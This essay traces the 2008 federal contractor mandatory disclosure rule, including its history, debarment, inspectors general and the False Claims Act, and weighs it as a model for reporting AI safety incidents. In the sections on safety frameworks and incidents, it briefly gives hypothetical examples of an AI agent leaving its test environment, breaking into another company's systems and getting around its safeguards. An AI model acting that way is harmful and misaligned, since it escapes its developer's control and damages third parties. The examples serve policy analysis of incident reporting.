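# The 2008 contractor mandatory disclosure rule as a model for AI safety incident reporting

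## Federal contracts, inspectors general and debarment

Since December 2008, the mandatory disclosure rule has required companies that sell to the United States government to report certain offences by their own staff and subcontractors. The rule is a set of changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. A company with credible evidence of fraud, bribery or a similar violation tied to one of its federal contracts must promptly tell the inspector general of the agency concerned in writing. If a senior manager knows of such evidence and the company does not report it, the government may stop giving it contracts.

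Developers of the most capable AI models publish commitments about how they will test and control them, and some failures happen inside the developers' own test systems, where customers can't see them. A duty modelled on the 2008 rule would require developers with federal contracts to report serious accidents and broken commitments, or risk losing the government as a customer. The 2008 rule is far from a perfect model because its duty is violation-based, arising from evidence that someone broke a listed law. An AI system can do serious damage without anyone breaking a law, so a duty for AI vendors might have to be event-based, arising whenever a defined event happens, regardless of fault.

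### How a clause enters a contract

The Department of Defense (DoD), NASA, the General Services Administration (GSA, the government's central buying agency) and the Office of Federal Procurement Policy jointly issue and maintain the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), according to the Federal Register (2025). Part 52 of the FAR contains standard clauses for federal contracts. For each clause, an instruction elsewhere in the FAR, called a prescription, specifies which contracts must include it. The clause behind the 2008 rule is 52.203-13, *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct*, and its prescription is in Part 3. The clause applies to contracts worth more than $7.5 million that run for more than 120 days, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Contractor Disclosure Program*, a brochure for contractors.

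The contracting officer, the official with authority to sign, manage and end contracts on the government's behalf, includes the clause in the call for bids, and the company that signs the contract accepts it. Many clauses are included by a one-line reference to their number and title, but an Army instruction, *Contract clauses*, tells contracting officers to insert 52.203-13 in full. The contractor must then pass the substance of the clause down to its larger subcontractors. This requirement matters for AI because an agency often gets a model through a product from a cloud provider or software company, which holds the contract while the developer supplies the underlying model.

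A contract clause lets the government set rules for an industry's conduct, but it binds only the companies that sign and applies only when the FAR governs the purchase. Agencies can also buy research and prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which Congress created so that agencies could avoid much of the usual procedure. In response to a commenter on a debarment rule who asked for these agreements to be addressed, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025) states that "Neither OTA Agreements nor grants are covered in the FAR". An agency can still negotiate a disclosure duty into such an agreement, but no FAR prescription requires one.

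In June 2026 the White House budget office, OMB (2026), announced the first of three releases of proposed rules to overhaul the entire FAR. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), describes the changes to Part 3 as mainly stylistic, though 52.203-13 may be renumbered. Agencies have meanwhile moved to interim texts. The Department of Commerce (2025) put a revised Part 3 into effect on January 15, 2026, and its memorandum still lists the statute on notifying the government of violations. The revised Part 9 that the Department of Energy (2026) circulates keeps the debarment subpart.

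Under one of the proposals, the FAR Council, the interagency body that writes the regulation, would periodically ask the public whether clauses that no statute or executive order requires should expire. The disclosure duty has some protection from that review because Congress ordered it by statute in 2008. A reporting clause for AI vendors would have no such protection if agencies wrote it on their own authority.

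### Inspectors general

An inspector general heads a federal agency's Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent unit that audits the agency's programs and investigates fraud, waste and abuse. Inspectors general report to both Congress and the head of the agency, which gives them some independence from the officials whose contracts they examine.

The agency's Office of Inspector General (OIG) receives and checks contractor disclosures, and the contracting officer gets a copy. A contracting officer who learns of a possible violation must coordinate with the OIG. The Department of Defense OIG confirms receipt in writing, investigates if it sees reason to, and works out remedies with the Department of Justice and the part of the military concerned. It writes to the contractor again when it considers the matter closed. Brian Miller, then inspector general of the General Services Administration,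 described his office's program as in effect a standing task force of auditors, investigators and lawyers in *The Federal Acquisition Regulation Mandatory Disclosure Rule Program* (2012). The team reviewed the contractor's own analysis, interviewed its staff if necessary, and then either sought repayment or referred the case to the Department of Justice.

Staff in inspectors general's offices know how to trace money through a contract, but it is much less clear that they could judge an engineer's account of how a model got around its safeguards.

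### Suspension and debarment

The threat behind the rule is exclusion from federal business, through either suspension or debarment. Suspension is temporary and lasts until an investigation or court case ends. Debarment lasts for a set period that depends on how serious the conduct was, generally no more than three years under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Period of debarment*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*, officials may suspend a company on suspicion or after an indictment, whereas debarment follows a conviction, a civil judgment or the agency's own finding that the company committed the offence. Officials may also suspend or debar a contractor for other causes that affect its responsibility.

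The decision to exclude a company belongs to an agency's suspending and debarring official, who needs no court approval and may choose not to act even where a ground for exclusion exists. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Debarment, Suspension, and Ineligibility* allows agencies to exclude a company only for the government's protection and "not for purposes of punishment". The official therefore considers whether the government can safely deal with the company now, a quality that procurement lawyers call present responsibility.

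A company's efforts to correct misconduct therefore weigh heavily in the debarment decision. The debarring official should consider whether the company had working internal controls at the time, whether it told the government promptly, whether it disciplined the people involved and whether its managers understand how serious the conduct was. Once a ground for debarment exists, the company must show that it is responsible and that debarment is unnecessary. The official may also resolve the case through an administrative agreement, in which the company accepts conditions on its conduct and stays eligible for contracts.

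An exclusion covers the whole executive branch and every division of the company unless the decision is narrower. The agency enters it in the System for Award Management, the government's online contractor database, within three working days, and contracting officers must check the exclusion records there before they award a contract. A notice of proposed debarment is enough to bar the company from new contracts while it contests the proposal.

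Debarment has two large gaps. Agencies may let existing contracts continue, although they generally cannot extend them or add new work, and an agency head may make an exception for a compelling reason. The strength of the threat therefore depends on the company. An AI developer with mostly private customers has less to lose than a shipbuilder that relies on Navy contracts, and an agency that has built its work around one developer's model may be quick to find a compelling reason to exempt that developer.

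### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act is the civil law under which the government recovers money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company cannot avoid liability by deliberately not checking its claims. An honest mistake is not a violation.

Suppose a company tests software for an agency at $100 an hour. It invoices for 1,000 hours, or $100,000, though its managers know the staff worked only 600. The false part of the invoice is $40,000. The Act allows the government to recover three times its loss, here $120,000, plus a penalty for each false claim.

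The agency may never notice, because it sees the invoice but not the timesheets. An employee who sees both can sue the company on the government's behalf in a whistleblower suit. The employee files the complaint under seal, so the company does not learn of it at first, and the Department of Justice investigates and decides whether to take over. If the department takes over and the case succeeds, the employee normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery, which in this example would be $18,000 to $30,000. If the department declines and the employee wins alone, the share is 25 to 30 percent.

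The 2008 rule requires contractors to disclose violations of the False Claims Act, among other things, and whistleblower suits give that duty much of its practical force. A manager who considers hiding false timesheets has to consider that anyone who has seen them could sue. The Act puts no such pressure on an AI developer's manager over a safety failure, because it does not pay an engineer for revealing that a model escaped its controls unless a false claim for federal money was also involved.

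### Safety frameworks and AI safety incidents

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer typically names the capabilities that worry it, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and commits to testing for them and adding specified safeguards if a model reaches a given risk threshold. The developer writes the framework and can change it. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

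A framework breach is a failure to do what the framework commits the developer to do. If a company has undertaken to test every major model for cyberattack skills before release and ships one untested, that is a breach, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Outsiders would have trouble finding out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers whom California's governor asked for policy advice, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry and lists safety practices and testing before release among the subjects on which the public lacks information.

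An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or escapes its developer's control. One example is a model giving a criminal working help with an attack on a hospital network. Another is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) leaving its test environment and breaking into another company's computers, even if it damages nothing there. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is a borderline case because the harm may come later, but the developer has lost control of who uses the model and how. Each reporting law draws these lines differently. An ordinary wrong answer from a chatbot is not a safety incident, and neither is an outage.

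Breaches and incidents do not always occur together, and a developer may follow its framework to the letter and still have an accident. Bommasani and colleagues use this reasoning to support adverse event reporting, a system for collecting reports of harm after a product is in use. They argue that even perfect safety policies would not prevent every bad outcome, and that existing regulators could often act on the reports without new powers over AI. They endorse no particular bill but advise lawmakers to choose reporting thresholds that fit their purpose. Possible measures they mention are the computing power behind a model and the number of people it affects. Procurement law mostly uses dollar thresholds, which are a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

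### The AI developers that sell to the government

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI stand out among the government's direct suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million to each of them. GSA announced government-wide deals with all four in August and September 2025, at a dollar or less per agency. Amazon and Microsoft also matter because they sell access to their own and other companies' models through their government cloud services.

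Anthropic's place on this list has been in dispute since early 2026. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic went to court over the decision in March. Because the Pentagon relied on supply-chain law rather than the debarment rules, the episode is not a precedent for debarring a developer that conceals an accident, but it does show that the government is willing to cut off a leading developer.

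Whether the disclosure clause applies depends partly on a deal's form and size. The Pentagon's contract notice described OpenAI's $200 million award as an other transaction agreement, which puts it outside the FAR, so 52.203-13 does not automatically apply. A one-dollar order is far below the clause's $7.5 million threshold, although a reseller's larger contract might carry the clause. The ground for debarment is broader, since a knowing failure to disclose can count against a company on any government contract, whatever its size.

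## Voluntary and mandatory disclosure before 2008

For two decades before the 2008 rule, contractors could mostly choose whether to tell the government about fraud within their companies. From 1986, the Pentagon ran a program that favored companies that disclosed fraud. In 2004, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, began requiring disclosure in its contracts. Officials and industry both drew on experience with these two arrangements when they debated in 2007 and 2008 whether to make disclosure mandatory.

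### The Pentagon's Voluntary Disclosure Program

The Voluntary Disclosure Program grew out of the Packard Commission, a panel on defense management that President Reagan set up and David Packard chaired. In February 1986 the commission concluded, in a passage Miller quotes, that contractors had "a legal and moral obligation" to report misconduct they found in their own reviews. A number of defense contractors then formed the Defense Industry Initiative on Business Ethics and Conduct and agreed to monitor their own compliance and report violations voluntarily. That July, Deputy Defense Secretary William Taft wrote to contractors to encourage the practice, and the Pentagon opened the program to handle the reports.

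A company entered the program by contacting the Pentagon inspector general's office. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The Department of Defense Voluntary Disclosure Program* (1990), it had to describe the suspected fraud, name the divisions affected and, if it knew, give the likely cost to the government. The inspector general's staff then asked military investigators, the Pentagon's contract auditors, the FBI and the Justice Department whether they were already handling the matter. A company did not qualify if it came forward only because it expected the government to find out. To qualify, a company also had to report on behalf of the business, correct the problem, repay money where appropriate and cooperate with investigators.

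If the inspector general's office accepted the case, the company signed a standard contract called the XYZ agreement. The company could then investigate itself, and the office asked for the results within 60 days of the first disclosure. Military investigators and auditors checked the company's findings, and the Justice Department decided whether to prosecute or sue.

By disclosing, a company mainly gained time and some control over the inquiry. The government generally waited for the company's report before investigating, and the Pentagon did not start suspension or debarment proceedings until it had verified the facts. The Justice Department agreed not to use the report's narrative as the company's own admission in court, although it could follow up leads from the report and use the report freely against individual employees. The company could also expect to pay less than triple damages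 and to reach one settlement with all the agencies involved. Unlike no-blame reporting in aviation, the program did not promise immunity to anyone.

Pentagon leaders considered compulsion and decided against it. Taft wrote to contractors again in August 1987 that the department would encourage disclosure "without legally or contractually mandating" it, apart from a duty that Congress had recently created for kickbacks. Commenters quoted in the preamble to the final rule, in the Federal Register (2008), recalled that a 1986 proposal for mandatory disclosure had failed on "state action" grounds. The worry was that a company investigating its staff on government orders might count as an arm of the government, which would bring constitutional limits on how it treated them. Richard Cheney, as defense secretary, later withdrew a proposed rule on corporate codes of conduct because he thought that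 contractors had to adopt them voluntarily for the codes to mean anything. (The preamble dates this to 1988, but the notice it cites appeared in 1989.)

### The decline in reports and the 1996 audit

The Pentagon recorded 18 disclosures in fiscal 1986, most of them made before the program formally opened, then 44 in 1987 and a peak of 58 in 1988. The number fell to 44 in each of the next two years and to 25 in 1994. By December 2008, Miller writes, the program was receiving fewer than ten a year. *The Department of Justice's Call for Integrity* (Styles 2008) reports five for 2006 and two for 2007. Angela Styles, a lawyer for contractors who had previously headed the White House's procurement policy office, did not advocate the new rule.

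The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the program at the request of Senator Charles Grassley. Its report, *DOD Procurement* (1996), shows that most disclosures came from the largest contractors. By September 1994, 138 contractors had made 325 disclosures, and 48 of the top 100 defense contractors had made 222 of them. The other 103 came from 90 companies, out of more than 32,000 that did business with the Pentagon.

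Of the 129 cases that the government had closed, 81 (63 percent) brought in less than $100,000, including 52 that brought in nothing. Only 15 brought in $2 million or more. The most common subjects were charging costs to the wrong contract, with 57 cases, and delivering something other than what the contract specified, with 32. The Pentagon credited the program with $290 million in recoveries, but GAO found the figure too high. It included $75 million that a contractor had billed too early and that the Pentagon later paid in full, once the contractor had earned it. GAO argued that the government had lost only the interest on that money.

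The government was slow to handle the disclosures it received. Closed cases had taken 2.8 years on average, and a quarter had taken more than four. Another 173 cases were still open and averaged 3.5 years old, including 29 of the 44 disclosed in fiscal 1990. In closed cases, the contractors' own investigations took about 21 percent of the time and the government's work about 52 percent. The program's manager told GAO that investigators often didn't file the progress reports due to him every 90 days and that the review meetings were not taking place, because staff were short and new cases took priority.

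A company thinking about disclosure could therefore expect years of uncertainty and, in many cases, a criminal inquiry into something that would end up costing it little. Contractors also told the Pentagon that an internal investigation could backfire, because any employee who learned of the fraud through it might file a whistleblower suit before the company was ready to report. Whistleblower suits about defense contracts did rise steadily after Congress increased the whistleblower's share of the recovery in 1986, while disclosures fell. But GAO found no data to explain the fall, and only four of the 129 closed cases overlapped with a whistleblower suit.

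GAO's evidence was limited. Pentagon and Justice Department policy barred its auditors from the open files, and grand jury secrecy and court orders barred them from much of the closed ones. The Pentagon's database contained errors but was the only comprehensive source. In its comments on GAO's draft report, the Justice Department praised the program and called it a model for other voluntary disclosure programs. By then the annual number of disclosures had fallen to less than half its peak.

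### The National Reconnaissance Office's clause

The NRO also began with a voluntary scheme, under which contractors could refer suspected fraud to its inspector general, but Miller reports that they rarely did so. In 2004 the agency added a clause to its acquisition manual that required contractors to report "possible violations of federal law or illegal intelligence activities" related to the contract.

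The wording is broader than that of the 2008 rule. "Possible violations" is a low threshold, which a rumor might meet, and "federal law" covers far more than fraud and bribery. The reference to intelligence activities also suggests that the agency was worried about more than financial loss. Managers of a satellite program need to know quickly if a supplier's employee has broken the rules on surveillance, regardless of what the violation costs the taxpayer. That concern is closer to AI safety than anything in the Pentagon's program, because the harm has no obvious dollar value.

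In 2006 the agency reported that its fraud prevention work had revealed misconduct it would not have learned about by waiting for complaints. The NRO's inspector general, who signed a federal fraud task force's comments on the proposed 2008 rule, wrote that contractors reported more wrongdoing and did so earlier, and that working relationships were good. Supporters said relations improved because contractors could point to their contractual duty to report, whereas those that volunteer damaging information can face criticism or even a lawsuit for providing it.

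Some contractors described a much less friendly arrangement. One commenter in the Federal Register complained that the inspector general's office had used the clause to involve itself in every part of companies' ethics work and internal investigations. According to the commenter, its agents had investigated employees for a federal offense because they left early while reporting that they were at work, even though their companies had already disciplined them. Others doubted that the clause was as productive as the agency claimed, or argued that an intelligence agency's experience after September 11, 2001 was a poor guide for ordinary purchasing.

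The preamble's discussion of the NRO gives no figures from either side for the number of reports before and after 2004, the money recovered or how many reports proved worthless. Officials who ran or supported the program vouched for it, while its critics relied on anecdotes. The clause had been in force for only about three years when the Justice Department cited it as an example, and it applied to companies that worked under unusually close supervision. The NRO's experience showed that an agency could impose such a duty without driving its suppliers away, but it was weak evidence that the duty would uncover more fraud across the government.

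### The dispute of 2007 and 2008

In October 2006, the Justice Department created the National Procurement Fraud Task Force, which brought together prosecutors, the FBI and inspectors general. Alice Fisher, the head of the department's Criminal Division, chaired it, and Miller was vice chair. On May 23, 2007, Fisher wrote to Paul Denett, who ran the White House's procurement policy office, to ask for a change to the FAR. She wanted contractors to notify the government when they discovered fraud or an overpayment, and she wanted the government to be able to suspend or debar those that didn't.

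Fisher argued that few companies had taken up the Pentagon's invitation to report, and that the government required less of contractors than of banks and healthcare providers, which already had to report certain kinds of fraud. Contractors had led on compliance programs in the 1980s, but other industries had since overtaken them. She also cited the NRO, which had told the department that its clause improved relations with contractors and helped it detect fraud.

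The two interagency councils that draft changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation published a proposed rule on November 14, 2007. Of the 43 responses they received, 36 addressed mandatory disclosure, and 17 of those opposed it. The supporters included six inspector general offices. When the councils published a second version in May 2008, the watchdog group POGO also backed the proposal and wanted it to go further.

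Much of the argument was about why disclosures to the Pentagon's program had fallen. Opponents suggested that there might be fewer violations to report, since the ethics programs of the 1980s were supposed to prevent fraud. They added that the Pentagon had stopped promoting the program, that the program was slow, and that companies were taking their problems to contracting officers or other agencies. Styles wrote that contractors routinely disclosed outside the formal program and settled these matters without a referral to the Justice Department. Other commenters said voluntary reporting to the Justice Department's antitrust division and the State Department's arms export office was doing well.

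The councils accepted that violations might have become rarer but said prosecutors were still bringing significant numbers of cases that no contractor had disclosed. They dismissed the antitrust comparison because that program gives immunity to the first company to report a conspiracy, which makes no sense when a company has defrauded its customer on its own. They also noted that contractors offered no specific evidence of the informal disclosures.

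That last reply was fair, but the government's evidence had a similar gap. A count of disclosures is informative only alongside the number of violations that companies found but didn't report, which nobody knew. At a House hearing in April 2008, Barry Sabin of the Justice Department testified that he knew of no voluntary disclosure of fraud or material overbilling by any of the top 15 contractors in the previous two years (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *H.R. 5712, Close the Contractor Fraud Loophole Act*, 2008). Colleen Preston, who represented a trade association of service contractors, objected that he was treating the absence of reports as proof of hidden fraud. She said companies avoided the Pentagon's program because reporting led to a criminal process that lasted two or three years. GAO's figure of 2.8 years makes her explanation plausible.

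The most useful evidence for making disclosure mandatory came from an inspector general's office, which told the councils that contractors had not reported the vast majority of the contractor crimes it investigated. This evidence at least starts from known crimes, but a company can't disclose what it has not discovered, and the office did not establish how often managers had known. One commenter had asked for cases in which a contractor's senior people knew of a violation and deliberately kept quiet, but the councils' answer did not include any.

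A commenter also objected that a penalty for silence might add too little to change a company's decision, and proposed rewards for disclosure instead. The duty to disclose arises only after someone has committed an offense, so the company already faces punishment when it decides. It will probably be punished for the offense if it reports but may escape punishment if it stays silent, and the penalty for silence matters only if the government finds out.

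Suppose a fraud has cost the government $10 million. Triple damages under the False Claims Act would be $30 million, but a company that comes forward can reduce this to double damages, or $20 million. If the company puts the chance of discovery at one half, silence has an expected cost of $15 million and is cheaper than disclosure. A penalty for silence makes disclosure cheaper only if it would cost the company more than $10 million, because a $10 million penalty raises the expected cost of silence to half of $40 million, or $20 million. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $170 million. Debarment could cost a large defense contractor that much, but probably not an occasional supplier.

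The councils did not answer the arithmetic directly. They replied that the rule took away no existing rewards, because the debarment rules and the federal sentencing guidelines give credit for disclosure whether or not it is voluntary. Elsewhere in the preamble they made what seems the better argument. Several people inside a company may know of a violation and disagree about what to do. Once disclosure is a legal duty, an employee or company lawyer who wants to report has a much stronger case against a manager who does not.

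For AI vendors, the incentive objection depends on the incident. If a model escapes its test environment and nobody has broken a law, the company has no offense to hide, so a penalty for not reporting may be the only government penalty it faces. That penalty may still have to outweigh the company's fear of lawsuits and lost customers, but not a criminal case too.

Opponents also warned that employees would stop reporting problems to their managers if they knew everything would go to the government. Some expected companies to flood inspectors general with trivial reports because the proposed trigger, "reasonable grounds to believe" that a crime had occurred, was so vague. The councils said little about the effect on employees, except that they were confident a mandate would strengthen the case for disclosure inside the company. They did act on the complaint about vagueness, with help from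 the Justice Department. The Department of Justice (2008) offered in its January 14 comments to limit the duty to fraud, conflicts of interest, bribery and gratuities, to set a three-year time limit, and to state that companies need not give up attorney-client privilege. The councils later settled on "credible evidence" as the threshold, which the department had recommended after talks with industry.

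The evidence showed that the voluntary program had become nearly inactive. It did not show how much fraud contractors were concealing, or that a legal duty would lead them to disclose it. When asked for empirical support, the councils cited favorable testimony about the NRO and the fact that Congress had by then passed a law. The case for the rule rested largely on the reasonable judgment that companies paid with public money should have to report fraud against the public, rather than on evidence that mandatory disclosure works.

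### The Close the Contractor Fraud Loophole Act

Congress became involved because the disclosure clause proposed in November 2007 exempted contracts performed entirely overseas and purchases of commercial items, meaning goods and services of the kind sold on the open market. Denett told the House hearing that officials had modeled the overseas exemption on an old Defense Department rule about hotline posters. The commercial exemption followed a law directing agencies to buy commercial products on terms close to those of the ordinary market.

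The overseas exemption was hard to defend while the United States was spending heavily on contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan. Sabin testified that the Justice Department had charged 46 people and companies with contract fraud connected to Iraq, Kuwait and Afghanistan. Representative Peter Welch of Vermont introduced a bill to close both gaps, and Edolphus Towns, who chaired the hearing, said the exemption amounted to telling contractors to commit their fraud abroad.

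The administration objected more to the bill than to its aims. Denett called it unnecessary because the councils were already preparing to drop the exemptions, and Sabin preferred to finish the rulemaking first. The Justice Department had opposed the overseas exemption in January but accepted the one for commercial items. Preston defended the commercial exemption, arguing that sellers of the best commercial technology might refuse special terms written for one customer. AI developers, whose products are often commercial, could make the same objection today. If the exemption had survived, the clause would not cover much of what they sell to agencies, regardless of price.

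The councils' second proposal, published on May 16, 2008, removed both exemptions from the disclosure duty. Congress still legislated, and on June 30 the Close the Contractor Fraud Loophole Act became law as part of a supplemental spending act. It gave the councils 180 days to require contractors to notify the government of federal crimes and overpayments connected with their contracts, including overseas and commercial ones. It covered contracts worth more than $5 million that ran for more than 120 days.

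The Act made disclosure compulsory, but it did not mention violations of the False Claims Act, send the reports to inspectors general or make failure to disclose a ground for debarment. Commenters therefore asked the councils to drop these features from the rule. The councils kept them, replying that they had begun the rule as a matter of policy and could justify each part on its merits. So in the final rule, which they published that November, the basic duty to notify rests on the statute and the threat of debarment rests on the councils' own authority.

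## What the 2008 rule requires

The final rule, which took effect on December 12, 2008, created a duty to disclose in three provisions. Paragraph (b) of clause 52.203-13 makes disclosure a term of the contract. Paragraph (c) requires many of the same contractors to run an internal control system (procedures for finding and correcting misconduct) that includes disclosure. Part 9 of the FAR makes a knowing failure to disclose a ground for suspension or debarment, whether or not the company's contracts contain the clause. The three provisions, as published in the Federal Register, have different limits.

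| | Paragraph (b) of the clause | Paragraph (c), internal control system | Part 9, suspension and debarment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must disclose | Federal crimes of fraud, conflict of interest, bribery or gratuities; violations of the False Claims Act | The same | The same, plus significant overpayments |
| On which contracts | The contract with the clause, and its subcontracts | Any government contract the company performs, and its subcontracts | Any government contract the company has won, and its subcontracts |
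| Whose knowledge counts | The contractor's, with no rank specified | The contractor's, with no rank specified | A principal's |
| Recipient | The agency's OIG, with a copy to the contracting officer | The same | "The Government" |
| End of the duty | No date specified | At least three years after final payment | Three years after final payment |
| Exempt | Contracts below the threshold | Also small businesses and commercial purchases | Nobody |

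### Contracts, people and time limits

Suppose a company has a large Army contract with the clause and a small Interior Department contract without it, and one of its managers bribes an Interior official. Paragraph (b) of the clause does not require the company to report the bribe because it covers only the Army contract, but paragraph (c) does because it covers every government contract the company performs. Even if the company is exempt from paragraph (c), it can be debarred from federal contracting if a senior manager knows about the bribe and does not report it.

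Under each provision, the violation must be connected with the award, performance or closeout (final settling of accounts) of a contract. The first proposal referred to violations on "any Government contract", which might have obliged a company to report on its competitors, so the councils limited the final rule to a company's own contracts and the subcontracts under them. A prime contractor does not have to approve its subcontractors' ethics codes, and it risks debarment over a subcontractor's violation only if it knew of it and failed to disclose it. Subcontractors that have accepted the clause report violations in writing directly to the OIG. The Justice Department had pointed out that some of them might not want to report through the prime contractor.

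Commenters also worried about whose knowledge would count. Under federal criminal law, courts can attribute any employee's knowledge to the company, so a company might have been debarred for not disclosing something its managers had never heard of. The councils therefore limited the debarment ground to a failure by a principal, meaning an officer, director, owner, partner or person with primary management or supervisory responsibility, such as a plant manager. They wanted agencies to read the definition broadly and suggested it could include compliance officers and directors of internal audit. The failure must also be knowing. The councils rejected a government commenter's proposal to add "should have known", because principals have to disclose only what they know.

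Paragraph (b) has no such limit. It applies whenever "the Contractor has credible evidence", and the councils did not specify how senior an employee must be for evidence they hold to count as the company's. A shift supervisor who discovers a fraud and hides it from management might therefore put the company in breach of its contract without creating a ground for debarment.

The duty to disclose ends three years after final payment, a limit the Justice Department proposed. The councils had considered ending the duty at closeout, but the department told them that contract fraud often happens then. The three-year limit also matches most of the periods for which contractors must keep records. The councils reasoned that with much older contracts, evidence is harder to find and the violation is less relevant to whether the company is responsible now.

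Within that period, the debarment ground covers violations that predate the rule. If a company's managers had known since 2006 about fraud on a contract that was still open in December 2008, they had to disclose it. The councils measured promptness only from the day the rule took effect, however. Some commenters called this retroactive punishment. The councils replied that the fraud had always been illegal and only the duty to report it was new.

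A company normally reports to the OIG of the agency that awarded the contract. If a violation affects several contracts, paragraph (c) lets the company report to the agency with the largest one. Under a government-wide contract, such as a GSA supply schedule, the company must notify the OIGs of both the agency that placed the order and the agency that runs the basic contract. The councils chose inspectors general over contracting officers because contracting officers are not in a position to evaluate possible crimes. The debarment ground requires disclosure only to "the Government", so a company that writes only to the contracting officer might satisfy that wording while still breaching the clause.

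### The listed violations

The crimes on the list come from Title 18, the main federal criminal code. Conflict-of-interest offenses include handling a contract as an official while having a financial stake in it. Gratuities are gifts given to officials because of their official acts, but without the agreed exchange that would make them bribes. The November 2007 proposal had covered any federal crime connected with a contract. Commenters asked whether this would include a traffic offense by an employee driving across federal land for contract work, and predicted that inspectors general would receive reports of tax and workplace safety offenses outside their authority. The councils then adopted the Justice Department's shorter list.

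One inspector general asked the councils to add safety issues to the disclosure duty, but they declined, calling it outside the scope of the case. Federal law does protect individual employees who report dangers. The *Class Deviation* from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) bars defense contractors from punishing an employee for reporting "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an inspector general, Congress or certain other recipients. The 2008 rule does not require the employer to report the same danger unless it involves one of the listed violations.

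The councils added the False Claims Act to the list at the Justice Department's request. Opponents objected that companies and courts often disagree about what the Act covers, so a company might face debarment for misreading a difficult statute in good faith. The councils answered that officials could consider a genuine legal dispute when deciding whether a failure to disclose was knowing. They added that a whistleblower suit alone is not credible evidence of a violation, and that the Justice Department's refusal to join such a suit does not prove the company innocent.

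Investigators often don't know at the start whether an incorrect invoice is an honest overcharge, a civil violation or a crime, and finding out takes much the same work in each case. The Justice Department made a similar argument for including overpayments in the debarment ground, since a company that must disclose all three doesn't have to decide which one it has found before it reports.

Standard payment clauses already required contractors to report and return any overpayment they noticed, and the councils relied on those clauses to meet the 2008 statute's requirement for notice of overpayments. Part 9 added the threat of exclusion, but only for "significant" overpayments. The councils did not put a dollar figure on "significant". They said it depends on the circumstances as well as the amount, and they left the judgment to the debarring official. They excluded contract financing payments,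 the advances and installments that the government pays while work continues, because these often rest on estimates that the parties later correct. They meant to cover overpayments that the company knows will leave it with money it has not earned.

The qualifier "significant" does not apply to the listed violations, so a contractor must report a $500 fraud as well as a $5 million one, although the government is likely to respond very differently to the two.

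### Credible evidence

Commenters could not tell whether mere suspicion would meet the proposed trigger, "reasonable grounds to believe", and one thought the standard might be even lower than probable cause, which police need for an arrest. One commenter also feared that employees might sue an employer that had reported them on grounds that later proved weak.

The councils explained that the Justice Department's alternative, "credible evidence", sets a higher standard and gives a company time to make a preliminary examination before it decides whether to disclose. The company must take the steps it considers sufficient to determine whether the evidence is credible, but it does not have to carry out a complex investigation. Until it has determined that the evidence is credible, there can be no "knowing failure to timely disclose". The councils also rejected a government agency's suggestion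 that companies report a "potential" violation, because they thought this would produce too many unnecessary disclosures.

The credible evidence standard is workable for a company that wants to comply, but it leaves much of the decision to that company, which has the most to lose from reporting. A manager who does not want to report can delay by repeatedly asking for another interview. Neither the clause nor Part 9 defines credible evidence, so the fullest official account of the term is the councils' explanation in the preamble, which is not part of the regulation. The phrase "reasonable steps" suggests a limit, because a company that deliberately avoids checking an obvious problem would struggle to call its steps reasonable.

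The councils' cost estimates assumed that companies would check allegations of wrongdoing in the ordinary course of business. The councils estimated 284 disclosures a year at 60 hours each, or about $1.7 million in total. They had first allowed three hours per disclosure but raised the figure after a commenter called it woefully inadequate. The 60 hours cover writing the report and reviewing it within the company, but not the investigation beforehand. Another commenter estimated that an investigation by outside lawyers would cost between $1 million and $20 million. The councils did not accept that the rule would impose such costs, since it does not require any particular level of investigation. That is strictly correct, but a company deciding whether it has credible evidence of a crime will often want a lawyer's advice before it writes to an inspector general.

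### Timely disclosure

The 2008 statute calls for "timely" notification, and the rule repeats the word without defining it. An inspector general's office wanted disclosure within 30 calendar days. Other commenters suggested 60 days to work out whether there were grounds to report, or 90 days for any report. The councils decided that a fixed period such as 30 days would be arbitrary and cause more problems than it solved, particularly over when the 30 days begin.

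This objection has some force for fraud. Evidence of false billing usually builds up slowly, from a complaint, a comparison of records and a few interviews, and two honest managers could disagree by weeks about when it became credible. With a fixed deadline, companies and agencies would have argued about when the clock started. Without one, however, a company does not know how long it has to disclose, and an agency cannot point to a date on which the company was late. The starting date is much easier to settle when a duty begins with an observable event, such as a fire or a computer outage.

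Several commenters feared that they would have to report before they had finished investigating. The Justice Department expected a company to make an initial disclosure, continue its inquiry and then report its findings. It asked the councils to make clear that the rule allowed this. In their discussion of cooperation, the councils wrote that interpreting the rule to limit internal investigations would clearly conflict with its intent.

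### Privilege, cooperation and confidentiality

Companies usually have lawyers run their internal investigations. Attorney-client privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice, and the work product doctrine protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation, such as interview notes. Many commenters feared that the government would treat a company that withheld such material as uncooperative. The councils doubted that a regulation could legally force anyone to give up these protections, but they still stated in the clause that a contractor does not have to waive either one. Under the clause, employees also do not have to waive their own attorney-client privilege or their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination.

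The protection covers communications with lawyers and the lawyers' work, but not the underlying facts. If an employee tells the company's lawyer that he falsified test results, the company can withhold the lawyer's memorandum of the conversation but must still disclose the falsified results. The councils noted that companies in the Pentagon's voluntary program had routinely reported wrongdoing without handing over such memoranda.

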